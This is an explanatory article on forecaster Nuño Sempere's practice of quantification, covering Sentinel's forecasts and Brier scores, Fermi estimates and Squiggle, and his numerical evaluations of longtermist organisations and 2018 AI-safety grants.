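# "Measure is unceasing": Nuño Sempere's practice of constant quantification

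## The motto, its author and the habit of revising probabilities

Nuño Sempere is a Spanish forecaster who runs Sentinel, a small team that watches the news for early signs of global catastrophe and publishes its forecasters' probabilities every week. "Measure is unceasing" is the title of his website. Read as a norm, it means that people should state their beliefs as numbers and keep revising them as evidence comes in. Sempere does this for events such as wars and elections. He has also tried to estimate how much good a charity or a research project does, which is harder. Much of that work grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good.

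In March 2025, for example, Sentinel's forecasters gave an 18% chance that, by the end of the year, the UN and its Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the global standard for assessing hunger crises, would find famine in some part of Gaza. By 4 August they had raised the probability to 41%, with estimates ranging from 25% to 50%, according to Sentinel's *Gaza hunger, US GDP growth driven by AI capex* (2025). Food consumption and acute malnutrition had already passed two of the IPC's three thresholds, but nobody could show that deaths had reached the third, about 420 a day for a population of 2.1 million. The forecasters thought that Gaza had probably reached famine in the everyday sense, but that Israel might let in enough aid to keep the territory below the IPC's technical threshold.

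The IPC announced a famine 18 days later, on 22 August, in what CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine* (2025) describes as the sixth IPC assessment of Gaza. The finding covered Gaza governorate, one of five in the Gaza Strip. Conditions in North Gaza were probably as bad or worse, but *GRFC 2025 September Update* (2025), an edition of the Global Report on Food Crises, explains that missing data prevented a classification there.

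Sentinel's question therefore resolved as a yes. Naming the IPC in the question made it easier to resolve. A nearly identical question on a public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open's *Will the UN officially declare that a famine exists in any part* (2025), required an official UN declaration, which the IPC cannot make by itself. The site's staff had to contact the office of the Secretary-General's spokesperson before resolving it as a yes.

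### What the revision gained

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything always gives 0.25. The March forecast scores (1 − 0.18)² = 0.67 and the August forecast scores (1 − 0.41)² = 0.35. The revision cut the score by almost half, but the August forecast still did worse than a forecast of 50% would have.

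The gain also came late. Forecasting tournaments commonly average a forecaster's score over every day a question is open. If the 18% forecast stood unchanged from March until 4 August, Sentinel's average score up to the announcement would be about 0.64, hardly better than if the team had never revised it.

How much should a forecaster expect to gain by revising, before the outcome is known? Suppose the forecaster now believes that the chance is p but leaves an older figure q in place. The expected Brier score is

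p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, and no choice of q reduces it. The second is the penalty for reporting an outdated probability. It vanishes only when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. For someone who had come to believe 41%, replacing the old 18% improved the expected score by (0.41 − 0.18)², or about 0.05. The actual improvement was larger, at 0.32, because the famine finding came. Without one, the revision would have worsened the score by 0.14.

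Sentinel reported in the same August issue that it had missed a forecast made a month earlier, when its forecasters gave a 44% chance that a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, lasting at least a week, would begin within 30 days. The forecast scores 0.19, which is better than either famine forecast. Events with a 44% chance should fail to happen more often than not, so a single failure is weak evidence against the forecast. The team gave a 17% chance that a ceasefire would begin in the next 30 days. One took effect only in October, according to Sentinel's *Gaza ceasefire agreed, Trump threatens 100% tariffs on China, OpenAI subpoena controversy* (2025).

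Some revisions follow a single piece of news. The forecasters put the chance of a ceasefire in Ukraine by 1 October at 27% before Presidents Trump and Putin met in Alaska in August 2025, and at 9% afterwards. Sempere's explanation, in *NunoSempere's Quick takes* (2020), a running thread on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, was that Trump had not pressed Russia at the meeting and had adopted Putin's aim of a comprehensive peace agreement, which would take much longer to negotiate than a truce. Other revisions are smaller, as when Sentinel (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance of a US airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December from 61% to 52% within a week in the autumn of 2025.

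The team has had later misses too. In April 2026 its forecasters gave the Democrats a 41% chance of taking the US Senate, according to Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*. The Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026).

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine in Gaza by end of 2025 (March 2025) | 18% | Yes | 0.67 |
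| The same question (August 2025) | 41% | Yes | 0.35 |
| Gaza ceasefire within 30 days (July 2025) | 44% | No | 0.19 |
| Gaza ceasefire within 30 days (August 2025) | 17% | No | 0.03 |
| Ukraine ceasefire by 1 October 2025 (before the Alaska meeting) | 27% | No | 0.07 |
| The same question (after the meeting) | 9% | No | 0.01 |
| Democrats take the US Senate (April 2026) | 41% | Yes | 0.35 |

Seven forecasts are far too few to judge the team by, but the three forecasts of events that happened were all below 50%, and every revision moved closer to the actual outcome.

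### How Sentinel arrives at a number

Each published figure combines estimates from a few people, who may disagree widely. In September 2025 Sempere listed five estimates of the chance that Nicolás Maduro would still be in power in Venezuela on 1 January 2026: 30%, 90%, 92%, 95% and 96%. The published figure was 88%, while a plain average would have been 81%. On whether US troops would be reported on the ground in Venezuela that year, four forecasters said 3%, 7%, 8% and 55%. The published figure was 11%, while a plain average would have been 18%.

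Both published figures match another method, the geometric mean of the odds. This method converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, and converts the nth root of the product back into a probability. In these two cases, it gives the lone dissenter less influence than a plain average would. Readers who see only the 11% would not guess that one forecaster thought the event more likely than not, which is a good reason to publish the spread alongside it.

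Each brief also carries an alert level, which was green on 4 August 2025. On 22 September the team raised it to yellow, a signal for a reserve group to pay closer attention. Sempere gave three reasons: Russian jets had entered Estonian airspace, a US regulator had pressed a television network over a comedian, and researchers had used AI to design variants of a simple virus.

The Brier score is least informative about catastrophes, which Sentinel exists to warn of. In the April 2026 issue, the forecasters considered an agreement among US states to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. They put the chance of a US civil war by 2030 at 2% if the agreement took effect and stood, and at 1.6% otherwise. If no war comes, those forecasts would get Brier scores of 0.0004 and 0.0003. It would take a very large number of such questions to show which of two forecasters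 that far apart was better, and the 2% can be scored only if the agreement reaches its threshold in time, which the team thought 12.5% likely. Trusting the 2% therefore mostly means trusting the team's record on ceasefires and elections, and assuming that the same skill applies to catastrophes.

### The phrase and the practice

The motto heads *Gossip*, a page of dated notes on Sempere's website, and opens his Bluesky profile, where Sempere (2025) adds a second half, "disagreement is a ladder." The titles of his two Substack newsletters, *Forecasting Newsletter* and *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, don't use it. He doesn't explain either half of the motto or give a source for them in these places, so treating it as a norm is an interpretation of his practice, though that practice has been consistent for years.

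Sempere has bet money on some of his estimates. On 20 February 2022, four days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he bought about $1,500 of "yes" shares in a prediction market on whether Russia would invade that year. Such shares pay out only if the event happens, so their price works as a probability, and his purchase moved it from 38% to 50%. Within hours someone offered $40,000 at 45%, and Sempere noted that "we" then bought $20,000 of "yes" shares. That July he offered to bet on whether other people's projects would succeed.

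### From tournaments to Sentinel

Sempere studied mathematics and philosophy, dropped out, and started forecasting on Good Judgment Open and on CSET-Foretell, a platform set up by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. His forecasting group, Samotsvety, won the CSET-Foretell competition. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Sempere quotes in his EA Forum profile, said the team was about twice as good as the runner-up by relative Brier score. This score compares forecasters with the crowd on the same questions, so nobody gains by picking easy ones. The result is good evidence of skill, but it comes from one competition and reflects the work of a team.

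In 2020 he was a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and he then did independent research on forecasting, funded by a grant. He next worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), the nonprofit behind Squiggle, a small programming language for estimates. There he built Metaforecast, a search tool that gathers predictions from many platforms. Sempere wrote in an earlier version of his profile that he still maintained it; the current version links to a more up-to-date alternative. He also did a good deal of work for the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, but that work was wasted when FTX collapsed.

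By May 2023 Sempere was advertising consulting services, and his firm, Shapley Maximizers, sold estimates to people facing big decisions. Its profits paid for the start of Sentinel, which he was running by June 2024. He has since been winding down Shapley Maximizers.

Sempere stopped his *Forecasting Newsletter*, which had gained a few thousand subscribers, as his time became more valuable, but he later restarted it. In August 2025 he wrote that he would have to shift his career somewhat away from forecasting individual events, and might turn to financing growth in developing countries. But he has not left the field. In June 2026 *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, a page in the newsletter directory Reletter, listed 108 issues of the Sentinel brief and described him as the team's head of foresight and the writer of a monthly forecasting newsletter. In October 2026 his EA Forum profile still listed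 him as running Sentinel.

### Forecasts and value estimates

The *Forecasting* page of Sempere's website lists a post-mortem on the fall of Kabul, an estimate of the value of the questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, and a $5,000 challenge to quantify the impact of the careers that the advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks highest. The numbers in this work look alike, but only some of them will ever be checked against an outcome.

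A forecast is a probability given to an event whose outcome people will later see. Kabul fell on a known date, so anyone who had put a probability on it can calculate a Brier score. A value estimate is a number or range for how much good a project does, and usually no later event shows whether it was right. This is partly because a project's good is the difference between the world with it and the world without it, and nobody observes the world without it. People also disagree about what counts as good, and about how much a year of healthy life should weigh against a small cut in the risk of human extinction.

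In November 2020 Sempere listed reasons why upvotes on the EA Forum, though easy to observe, are a poor measure of a project's impact: introductory and well-written posts get more upvotes, as do posts by well-known authors, and some valuable projects never lead to a post. The commenter MichaelA replied that several of these features also raise a post's real impact, since a text that more people can follow does more good. They could not settle how weakly upvotes track impact, because neither had an independent measure of impact to compare with upvotes.

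One way around the problem is to forecast what a later evaluator will conclude. These forecasts can be scored, but the score measures agreement with the evaluator, who may be wrong.

When Sentinel raised its forecast from 18% to 41%, the announcement of 22 August showed within three weeks that the change had been an improvement. Someone who doubles an estimate of a charity's worth may never get such a check. In October 2025 Sempere took $20 billion as the sum that the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott had spent on climate and racial justice, and calculated that it would pay 40,000 people $100,000 a year to work full time for five years. Anyone can check the division, and accounts could confirm or correct the $20 billion, but neither would settle the value estimate, which is how much good those people would do.

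## How an estimate is built

In 2022 Sempere put a number on GovAI, a research group on AI governance that began at the University of Oxford. He wanted to know how much the group reduces existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. His answer appears in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, a post about a large funder close to EA that took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. He used a Fermi estimate, which means that he split the question into factors, guessed each one and multiplied the guesses:

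- a 12% chance that someone builds AGI, an AI with the full range of human abilities, before 2030
- a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, if it happens by then
- a 90% chance that the British builder is DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London
- a rise from 50% to 55%, thanks to GovAI, in the chance that it goes well

The product is 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 0.162%. Sempere reported 0.081%, exactly half. He had listed the initial 50% separately, and multiplying by it as well gives his figure. The rise from 50% to 55% already accounts for the starting point, so the extra factor should not be there. Halving the answer matters little in an estimate this rough, but readers can find the error only because he wrote the factors down instead of just calling GovAI very promising.

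One commenter found the estimate too optimistic and trusted it less than most similar estimates. It leaves out field-building (drawing people into AI governance), through which the commenter expected GovAI to have most of its effect. Sempere replied that the key number was the five-point rise, which he based mostly on GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, having become DeepMind's head of long-term strategy and governance. He called this reasoning very crude and could imagine a better figure anywhere from under 0.5 points to over 5, but he thought the estimate still meant something. The two views can both be right, since the total is too low if it omits a benefit and too high if the five points are inflated. Anyone who holds either view can change the model and get a new total.

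### Why several guesses can beat one

The method is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. At the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, Fermi dropped pieces of paper as the blast wave passed and used them to estimate the explosion at 10 kilotons of TNT. The true figure was 20 kilotons, according to *Fermi Estimates*, a guide to the technique. An answer within a factor of 10 or 20 is often enough to make a decision.

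Splitting a question helps because some guesses will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Suppose each of four guesses is typically off by a factor of three. Their product would be off by a factor of 3⁴ = 81 if all four erred in the same direction, but if the errors are independent, it will typically be off by a factor of about 3² = 9, because the exponent grows with the square root of the number of guesses. Splitting helps in this case if a direct guess would typically be off by more than a factor of nine.

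*Introduction to Fermi estimates* (Sempere, 2022) sketches a stronger proof, in which the relative error shrinks towards zero as the number of factors grows. The sketch divides the spread of the logarithm by its mean. That ratio depends on the unit of measurement, because switching from kilometres to metres raises the mean of the logarithm but does not change its spread. So the errors partly cancel, but the relative error need not shrink to zero.

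The post grew out of a class at a summer camp, where Sempere gave ranges for quantities that he could then look up. Six of them were:

| Question | Sempere's range | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| People with Covid in the UK, August 2022 | 67,000 to 3.4 million | 1.3 million |
| Person-years lived under the Soviet Union | 4 to 22 billion | 14.8 billion |
| Cost of the camp | $70,000 to $710,000 | about $170,000 |
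| US defence budget | $310 to $860 billion | $715 billion |
| Members of the Chinese Communist Party | 5 to 30 million | 96 to 100 million |
| Daily viewers of the US television host Tucker Carlson | 3.6 to 25 million | about 3 million |

These were 90% intervals, ranges that the estimator thinks have a 90% chance of containing the true value. Four of the six contained it. Someone whose intervals were accurate would miss two or more out of six about 11% of the time, so this is mild evidence that his were too narrow. The Covid question also shows that a second model can be worse than the first. As a check, he worked backwards from reported deaths and got a range of 30,000 to 680,000 cases, but the UK's official survey estimated 1.3 million.

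### Multiplying ranges

In Squiggle, QURI's estimation language, "1 to 10" stands for a lognormal distribution whose 90% interval runs from 1 to 10. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. For an interval from a to b, the logarithm has mean μ = (ln a + ln b)/2 and standard deviation σ = (ln b − ln a)/3.29, because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean. The quantity's median is e^μ and its mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). For "1 to 10", σ is 0.70, the median is 3.16 and the mean is about 4.0. The mean is higher than the median because the distribution has a long tail of large values.

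Sempere prefers lognormals for quantities that might vary over several orders of magnitude, partly because products of many independent quantities tend towards a lognormal. Sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution, and taking logarithms turns a product into a sum.

Multiplying the endpoints of two independent quantities, each "1 to 10", gives 1 to 100. This is too wide as a 90% interval, because independent quantities are rarely both near the top of their ranges or both near the bottom. The variances of the logarithms add, so the product has σ = √(0.70² + 0.70²) = 0.99. Its median is 10, and its 90% interval runs from 10/5.1 to 10 × 5.1, or about 2 to 51. The range from 1 to 100 is the 98% interval. With four such quantities, the correct 90% interval is 10 to 1,000, while multiplying the endpoints gives 1 to 10,000.

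This calculation assumes that the two quantities are independent. If they always rose and fell together, the 90% interval would be 1 to 100, and the mean of the product would be about 27 instead of 16. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms gives an interval of about 1.4 to 73. Negative correlation makes the interval narrower than 2 to 51.

In the GovAI estimate, "if so" makes each probability conditional on the earlier events, which accounts for one kind of dependence. But Sempere's errors may still be correlated. If he overrated DeepMind's progress, for example, he probably overrated both the chance of AGI before 2030 and the chance that it would be British. Multiplying the ranges as if they were independent would then give too narrow a range.

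Sempere redid that estimate with ranges: 1% to 30% for AGI before 2030, 10% to 50% for Britain, 80% to 100% for DeepMind and 0.1 to 10 percentage points for GovAI's effect. He used lognormal distributions, which have no upper limit, so he cut each one off at 100% and noted that another type of distribution would suit probabilities better. He reported a result of 0.52%, about six times his earlier figure. But multiplying those ranges gives a mean of about 0.052%, which is lower than his earlier figure and suggests a misplaced decimal point.

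The mistake doesn't change his conclusion. He cited a suggestion that funders should pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01% of existential risk removed, and at that price a reduction of 0.052% is worth $520 million to $5.2 billion. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant for the work at Oxford was $429,770. GovAI looks like an outstanding opportunity on either figure if the inputs are roughly right. However, nobody can look up those inputs as Sempere looked up the defence budget.

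### What ranges add, and what they cost

Ranges show how uncertain the mean estimate of 0.052% is, with a 90% interval from about 0.0006% to 0.2%, and where that uncertainty comes from. GovAI's effect on the odds accounts for about 60% of the variance of the estimate's logarithm, the date of AGI for 33%, Britain for 7% and DeepMind for well under 1%. This simple sensitivity analysis implies that an evaluator with a spare day should spend it studying GovAI's influence rather than DeepMind's rivals in Britain.

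Another use is to work out what further research is worth. Sempere (2022), in *Use distributions to more parsimoniously estimate impact*, urged the charity evaluator GiveWell to replace single figures with distributions, partly so that it could calculate the chance that a new charity would turn out better than its top recommendations. Suppose that an established charity is known to do 5 units of good per dollar and a new one does "1 to 10", with a mean of 4.0. A funder who has only the two averages picks the established charity. With the range, the funder can also calculate that the new one has a 26% chance of being better. A study that showed which charity was better before the funder gave away $10 million would, on average, do as much good as giving the established charity another $1.6 million.

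Ranges can also change the conclusion. Sempere's favourite example is *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans see no sign of other civilisations. In *Simple estimation examples in Squiggle* (2022), Sempere partly replicated it, assuming that life appears on every habitable planet. Multiplying the averages of his factors gives about 55 million detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, which makes the lack of any sign puzzling. The full distribution, however, gives a roughly 10% chance that the expected number is below one.

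Point estimates work well enough in simpler cases, such as multiplying independent quantities, where the mean of the product is the product of the means. *Making better estimates with scarce information*, a comparison of the two approaches, finds that point estimates are fine for multiplication but lose information in division. If a programme's cost per person is "1 to 10" dollars, the mean number of people it reaches per dollar is 0.40, while dividing one by the mean cost gives 0.25.

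Another commenter on the GovAI post thought that Sempere should have asked for single figures, because distributions slow people down and make errors more likely. This commenter had mostly looked at the point estimates. It was also unclear what a distribution over a probability represents. If someone thinks that a line of research has an 80% chance of being useless, should they multiply their whole estimate by 0.2, or report a wide distribution with most of its weight near zero?

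Sempere answered that it depends on the purpose, since the wide distribution describes the possible impact and its mean gives the expected value. He accepted that distributions take time to learn and add complexity. The commenter then proposed a clearer question to ask before making a grant: what will your best single estimate of its value be afterwards? A distribution over that later estimate has a definite meaning, and you need it to calculate the value of research.

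The objection is strongest when a funder must decide immediately and cares only about expected value. In that case, a GovAI estimate of exactly 0.052% leads to the same decision as one that ranges from 0.0006% to 0.2% with the same mean. The range is useful when the funder can learn more before deciding, or when the estimate is used in a larger one.

### From a narrow unit to a general one

Comparing a probability with other things requires converting it into an amount of good or harm. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sempere did this for the chance of a nuclear explosion in London. He multiplied three ranges: 0.5% to 5% a year for a direct confrontation between Russia and NATO, 1% to 20% for the use of nuclear weapons in Europe if that happened, and 5% to 30% for London being among the targets. The mean is about 0.02% a year, or 0.0016% a month. He assumed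 that a Londoner had 40 to 60 years left to live, so a month in the city meant an expected loss of about seven hours of life. Someone thinking of leaving can compare that loss with the trouble of moving.

As a starting point for the first range, he used Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of an event that has occurred s times in n trials at (s + 1)/(n + 2). Applied to the 31 years of relations between NATO and post-Soviet Russia, the rule gave him 5.9% if Turkey's shooting down of a Russian plane in 2015 counts as a confrontation and 3.0% if it doesn't. He chose a range with a mean of 2%, below both. The rule's figures would have made the annual risk about 0.06% or 0.03%, so his judgement of what counts as a confrontation changed the answer by a factor of up to three.

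Sempere (2022), in *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions*, generalises this conversion into a programme for comparing very different projects:

1. Choose a narrow unit for one type of project, such as malaria deaths averted or research papers adjusted for quality.
2. Estimate what each project achieves in that unit, with explicit uncertainty.
3. Convert narrow units into more general ones, such as years of healthy life.
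4. Settle the larger questions that the comparison depends on, or put numbers on them: how much an animal's welfare counts against a human's, for instance, or how heavily to discount the future.
5. Do more evaluations, more cheaply, with more researchers, with forecasters who predict what an evaluation would find, and with software.

He prefers units that add up, so that having twice as many is twice as good. The Brier score isn't such a unit, since halving it doesn't make a forecaster twice as useful, but it still shows who is more accurate. For the third step he cites existing conversion factors. GiveWell treated saving the life of a child under five as worth 117 doublings of a person's yearly consumption, and the UN's climate panel counted a tonne of methane as about 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century.

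Each conversion widens the range, but two wide ranges can still give a clear ranking. If one project is worth 1 to 1,000 and another 100 to 100,000, and the two are independent, the second has about a 94% chance of being better. An uncertain conversion factor that applies equally to both cancels out of the comparison.

The fourth step is the hardest. A commenter pointed out that the answers to some of these questions can turn a benefit into a harm, and that settling one question may uncover another that turns the harm back into a benefit. A lognormal distribution covers only positive values, so it cannot represent a project that might do harm. Sempere replied that people who avoid numbers face the same problem but notice it less.

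### The tools

Ozzie Gooen, who runs QURI, created Guesstimate in 2016, a web spreadsheet whose cells hold distributions. Its users have built more than 17,000 models, according to the Longterm Wiki. Squiggle, its successor, started from Guesstimate's notation and replaced the cells with code, so people can define functions and reuse parts of a model. Squiggle suits small, quickly written estimates, but it can't do Bayesian inference, which updates a model's distributions from data. QURI also runs Squiggle Hub, a free and open-source site that *Announcing Squiggle Hub* describes as a place to create and share Squiggle code. Sempere wrote squiggle.c, a small library for doing the same kind of random sampling in C, where large simulations run fast.

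Gooen (2025) writes in *Introducing Squiggle AI* that even experts in a subject struggled with the programming and often made errors in their models. Squiggle AI, which QURI launched in January 2025, lets them describe a question in plain English. A language model, at first Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drafts the code and corrects it until it runs, and can then revise suspicious results and add documentation. A full run cost 10 to 35 cents and usually took no more than three minutes. Gooen's time per model fell from two or three hours to between 10 and 30 minutes. In the months before the launch, only 30 people outside the team had used it, for a total of 168 runs. QURI later moved to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write models of roughly 500 lines, up from about 200.

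Quality is harder to establish than speed. Gooen warned that the models were often highly overconfident and left out important considerations, and that repeated runs on the same question could differ widely. One run valued the social benefits of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year. He recommended generating two to four models for each question and adjusting them heavily. The language models of early 2025 are now several generations old, and newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes. But QURI had no quantitative measure of how good the estimates were, partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most projects. QURI's *Enhancing Mathematical Modeling with LLMs* names the lack of clear benchmarks as an obstacle. Rerunning the code shows that Sempere's 0.52% for GovAI was wrong, but not whether the group raised the odds by five points.

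## Estimating the worth of organisations and AI-safety grants

Sempere tried to value whole organisations a year before his GovAI estimate. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) reviewed groups that give great weight to effects on the far future, such as preventing human extinction. He wanted to see how useful numerical evaluation would be for them, with GiveWell's comparable figures for charities as the model. He worked on this part-time for two weeks to a month and did not get as far as comparable figures. For each group, he listed the questions such a figure would depend on and tentatively answered some. To finish, he would have had to quantify the remaining uncertainties and convert every group's impact to a common unit.

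### Nine organisations and no common unit

The main part of the review covers nine organisations and uses a different kind of evidence for each. For LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, Sempere counted votes, although he had explained seven months earlier why upvotes are a poor measure of impact. He treated 100 votes on posts as equal to two weeks of a researcher's time, so the 40,000 votes of 2020 came to about 17 researcher-years, from a staff of about six.

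To evaluate the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, Sempere skimmed its researchers' past work. He considered about 5 researchers aligned with longtermist aims and about 14 unaligned or unproductive, and he was unsure about 4 more. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective". He liked the congressional testimony of CSET, the Georgetown centre behind CSET-Foretell, but couldn't tell whether it had changed any policy. He therefore relied on the judgement of Open Philanthropy, which had given $55 million to start the centre and was still funding it.

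80,000 Hours tracks the careers it has changed, but it said in its own review that these captured only a minority of its value. Sempere had found that estimating the total by dividing the measured part by its presumed share leads to large errors. If the measured part is worth 100 and its share is between 10% and 40%, the total could be anything from 250 to 1,000.

Even with good figures for each group, Sempere could not have ranked them without a rate for converting researcher-years into career changes or influence on Congress. He also noted that longtermists expect to do more good by working where good is harder to measure, which makes their projects hard to evaluate almost by design. In 2023, EA Forum users were still asking *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* One commenter answered that any evaluation would include unstated assumptions from the evaluator's worldview,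 and that the best anyone could do was judge people's track records and reasoning.

Sempere warned readers not to use his evaluations for real decisions, citing the number of errors he had made in two earlier ones. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) graded a longtermist fund's past grants after a quick online search for each. Of the 23 grants in his table, 11 had done as well as expected or better and 6 had done worse, while he found very little information on the other 6, which had received 36% of the money. He later counted two significant mistakes and about six minor ones in this evaluation, though he gave the number of grants as 24. In an evaluation of ten prize-winning EA Forum posts, he made significant errors on at least three.

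Those counts cover only the errors that somebody noticed. If errors are independent, a review of nine organisations has a 54% chance of containing at least one significant error at a rate of 2 in 24, and a 96% chance at a rate of 3 in 10. In this case, a reader found one within two days.

### ALLFED's model and Sempere's inputs

ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, studies how to produce food after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war that blocks out the sun. It had already built a model of its own impact in Guesstimate. The model combined the chance of a full-scale nuclear war, and of other catastrophes that would kill a tenth of humanity, with the difference ALLFED's work would make in each case. It gave a probability of about 95% that an extra dollar would do more good at ALLFED than in work on AI risk, and about 60% for the hundred-millionth dollar. A version by Anders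 Sandberg, who co-wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, gave about 100% and 80%.

With Sempere's inputs, the model gave 50% for an extra dollar and 15% for $100 million. The gap made him distrust the 95%. He also counted the 50% in ALLFED's favour, because the case for such work still held with much more pessimistic inputs.

David Denkenberger of ALLFED replied two days after the post appeared. Sempere had written that nobody answered his inquiries about ALLFED's budget and staff. Denkenberger could find no such inquiries, and Sempere concluded that he had probably confused two web addresses. More importantly, Sempere had misread an input that ranged from 3% to 50%. It was the share of a war's long-term damage that preparation would prevent, but he had read it as a share of humanity's entire future, which seemed far too much for one organisation to affect. In Denkenberger's example, a 10%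 chance of nuclear war within 30 years, times a 10% loss of humanity's long-term potential if it happens, times 50% of that loss prevented, is 0.5% of the future.

Sempere raised his own range for this input from 0–5% to 0–15% in the spreadsheet but did not change the post. He still thought ALLFED's numbers were too high. He imagined someone in 1980 who had $100 million and knew that a pandemic or a financial crisis was coming, but not the details. That person, he wrote, could hardly have made Covid or the crash of 2008 more than 10% better.

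Denkenberger answered that billions of dollars had already gone into preparing for pandemics, whereas ALLFED could find no preparations for feeding people through a catastrophe lasting several years. He thought that returns are generally logarithmic, so that each doubling of total spending does the same amount of good. If so, an extra dollar does a thousand times as much good in a field that has received $1 million as in one that has received $1 billion. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much the first dollars in a neglected field can buy, which can't be determined from a single historical analogy.

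### Overruling one's own model

Sempere endorsed the 50% but thought the 15% too low, and he didn't say which input he would change. People can have views about a model's output that don't come from the model, so accepting only one of two figures that come from the same inputs and arithmetic isn't necessarily inconsistent, though it may look so. When such a view conflicts with the output, either may be wrong, so a surprising output is a reason to look for a faulty input.

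A misread range had made ALLFED's work look less effective. Correcting it would raise the 15%, as Sempere's instinct suggested, but it would also raise the 50%, which he had accepted. He said the correction changed his estimates only slightly, so it may not account for all of his doubt.

An evaluator who rejects an output can change the inputs until the result seems right, and then check what else has changed. This risks tuning the model to give a preferred answer, but other people can dispute the new inputs, which they can't do when the evaluator only says that the true figure is "probably higher".

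### Comparing projects with each other

Evaluators can manage without a common unit by estimating relative values, which express one project's worth as a multiple of another's. People may also find this easier. Moss (2022) points out in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* that asking how much better A is than B is more concrete than asking what A is worth.

In Sempere's (2022) *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six researchers compared the value of 15 texts, which ranged from an EA Forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two texts at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable the first was as the second. The app chose the pairs by merge sort, a sorting method that needs at most 45 of the 105 possible comparisons and rules out circular rankings.

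For each text, Sempere then multiplied the ratios along every chain of comparisons linking it to a reference text, and took the geometric mean of the results. If three chains give values of 60, 20 and 25 times the reference, the text's value is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31.

The researchers ranked the texts in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how many times more valuable one text was than another. One person's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and another's spanned 12.6. Individual researchers were also inconsistent. Misha Yagudin's step-by-step answers implied that one text was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, while a direct comparison gave 33. Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent, but the ratio for one pair was either 10 or 50,000, depending on which comparisons were used to calculate it.

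Sempere had hoped to turn the group's average into a unit of research value and have forecasters predict how the group would rate new projects. After these results, he wanted better ways of getting people to state their judgements as numbers before trying this.

### Six researchers and nine grants

Later that year Sempere applied relative values to the nine grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. The grants were old enough for there to be some evidence of whether they had succeeded. At least four of his six participants had taken part in the earlier study, and each spent about two to three hours on the new one.

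He asked for the value of each grant in hindsight, counting only what would not have happened without it. If another funder would have stepped in, even a grant to an excellent project may be worth little. Vague definitions can ruin this kind of exercise. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* complained that a "5%" improvement in the US government's competence on AI risk was so poorly defined that about 30 good explanatory videos would probably exceed it.

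The participants began with the comparison app, which now accepted ranges. One judged the Wilson Center's AI policy seminars to be 1 to 10 times as valuable as a Stanford project on machine-learning security, and said that neither seemed to have achieved much.

They also filled in a tree of reference items, valuing each grant as a multiple of a reference grant in its category, and each reference grant as a multiple of one year's work by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI-safety researcher. If a grant is worth half its reference grant, and the reference grant is worth a fifth of a Christiano year, the grant is worth a tenth of a Christiano year. One participant guessed that such a year reduces existential risk by 0.03%, so this grant would reduce it by 0.003%. A tree needs fewer comparisons than the app, but an error about a reference grant affects every grant valued against it. One participant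 found the tree painful to fill in.

Some participants thought that certain grants might have done harm, but Sempere's method of averaging, the geometric mean, could not handle negative values. The geometric mean of 8 and −2 is the square root of −16, which is not a real number. For −8 and −2 the formula gives +4, so two judgements of harm average out to a benefit. One remedy, described in a comment under *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, is to pool the distributions into a mixture instead of averaging their means, though this takes more computing.

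Five participants completed both methods, which gave 45 pairs of ranges. Sempere was very surprised to see how often one person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap at all. It happened in 19 of the 45 pairs:

| Grant | Amount | Participants (of 5) whose two ranges did not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley, AI safety research | $1,145,000 | 1 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 class | $1,135,000 | 1 |
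| Ought, general support | $525,000 | 3 |
| Oxford, global politics of AI (GovAI) | $429,770 | 2 |
| Wilson Center, AI policy seminars | $400,000 | 2 |
| Scholarships for Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | about $159,000 | 2 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retraining programme | $150,000 | 2 |
| AI Impacts, general support | $100,000 | 2 |
| Stanford, machine-learning security | $100,000 | 4 |

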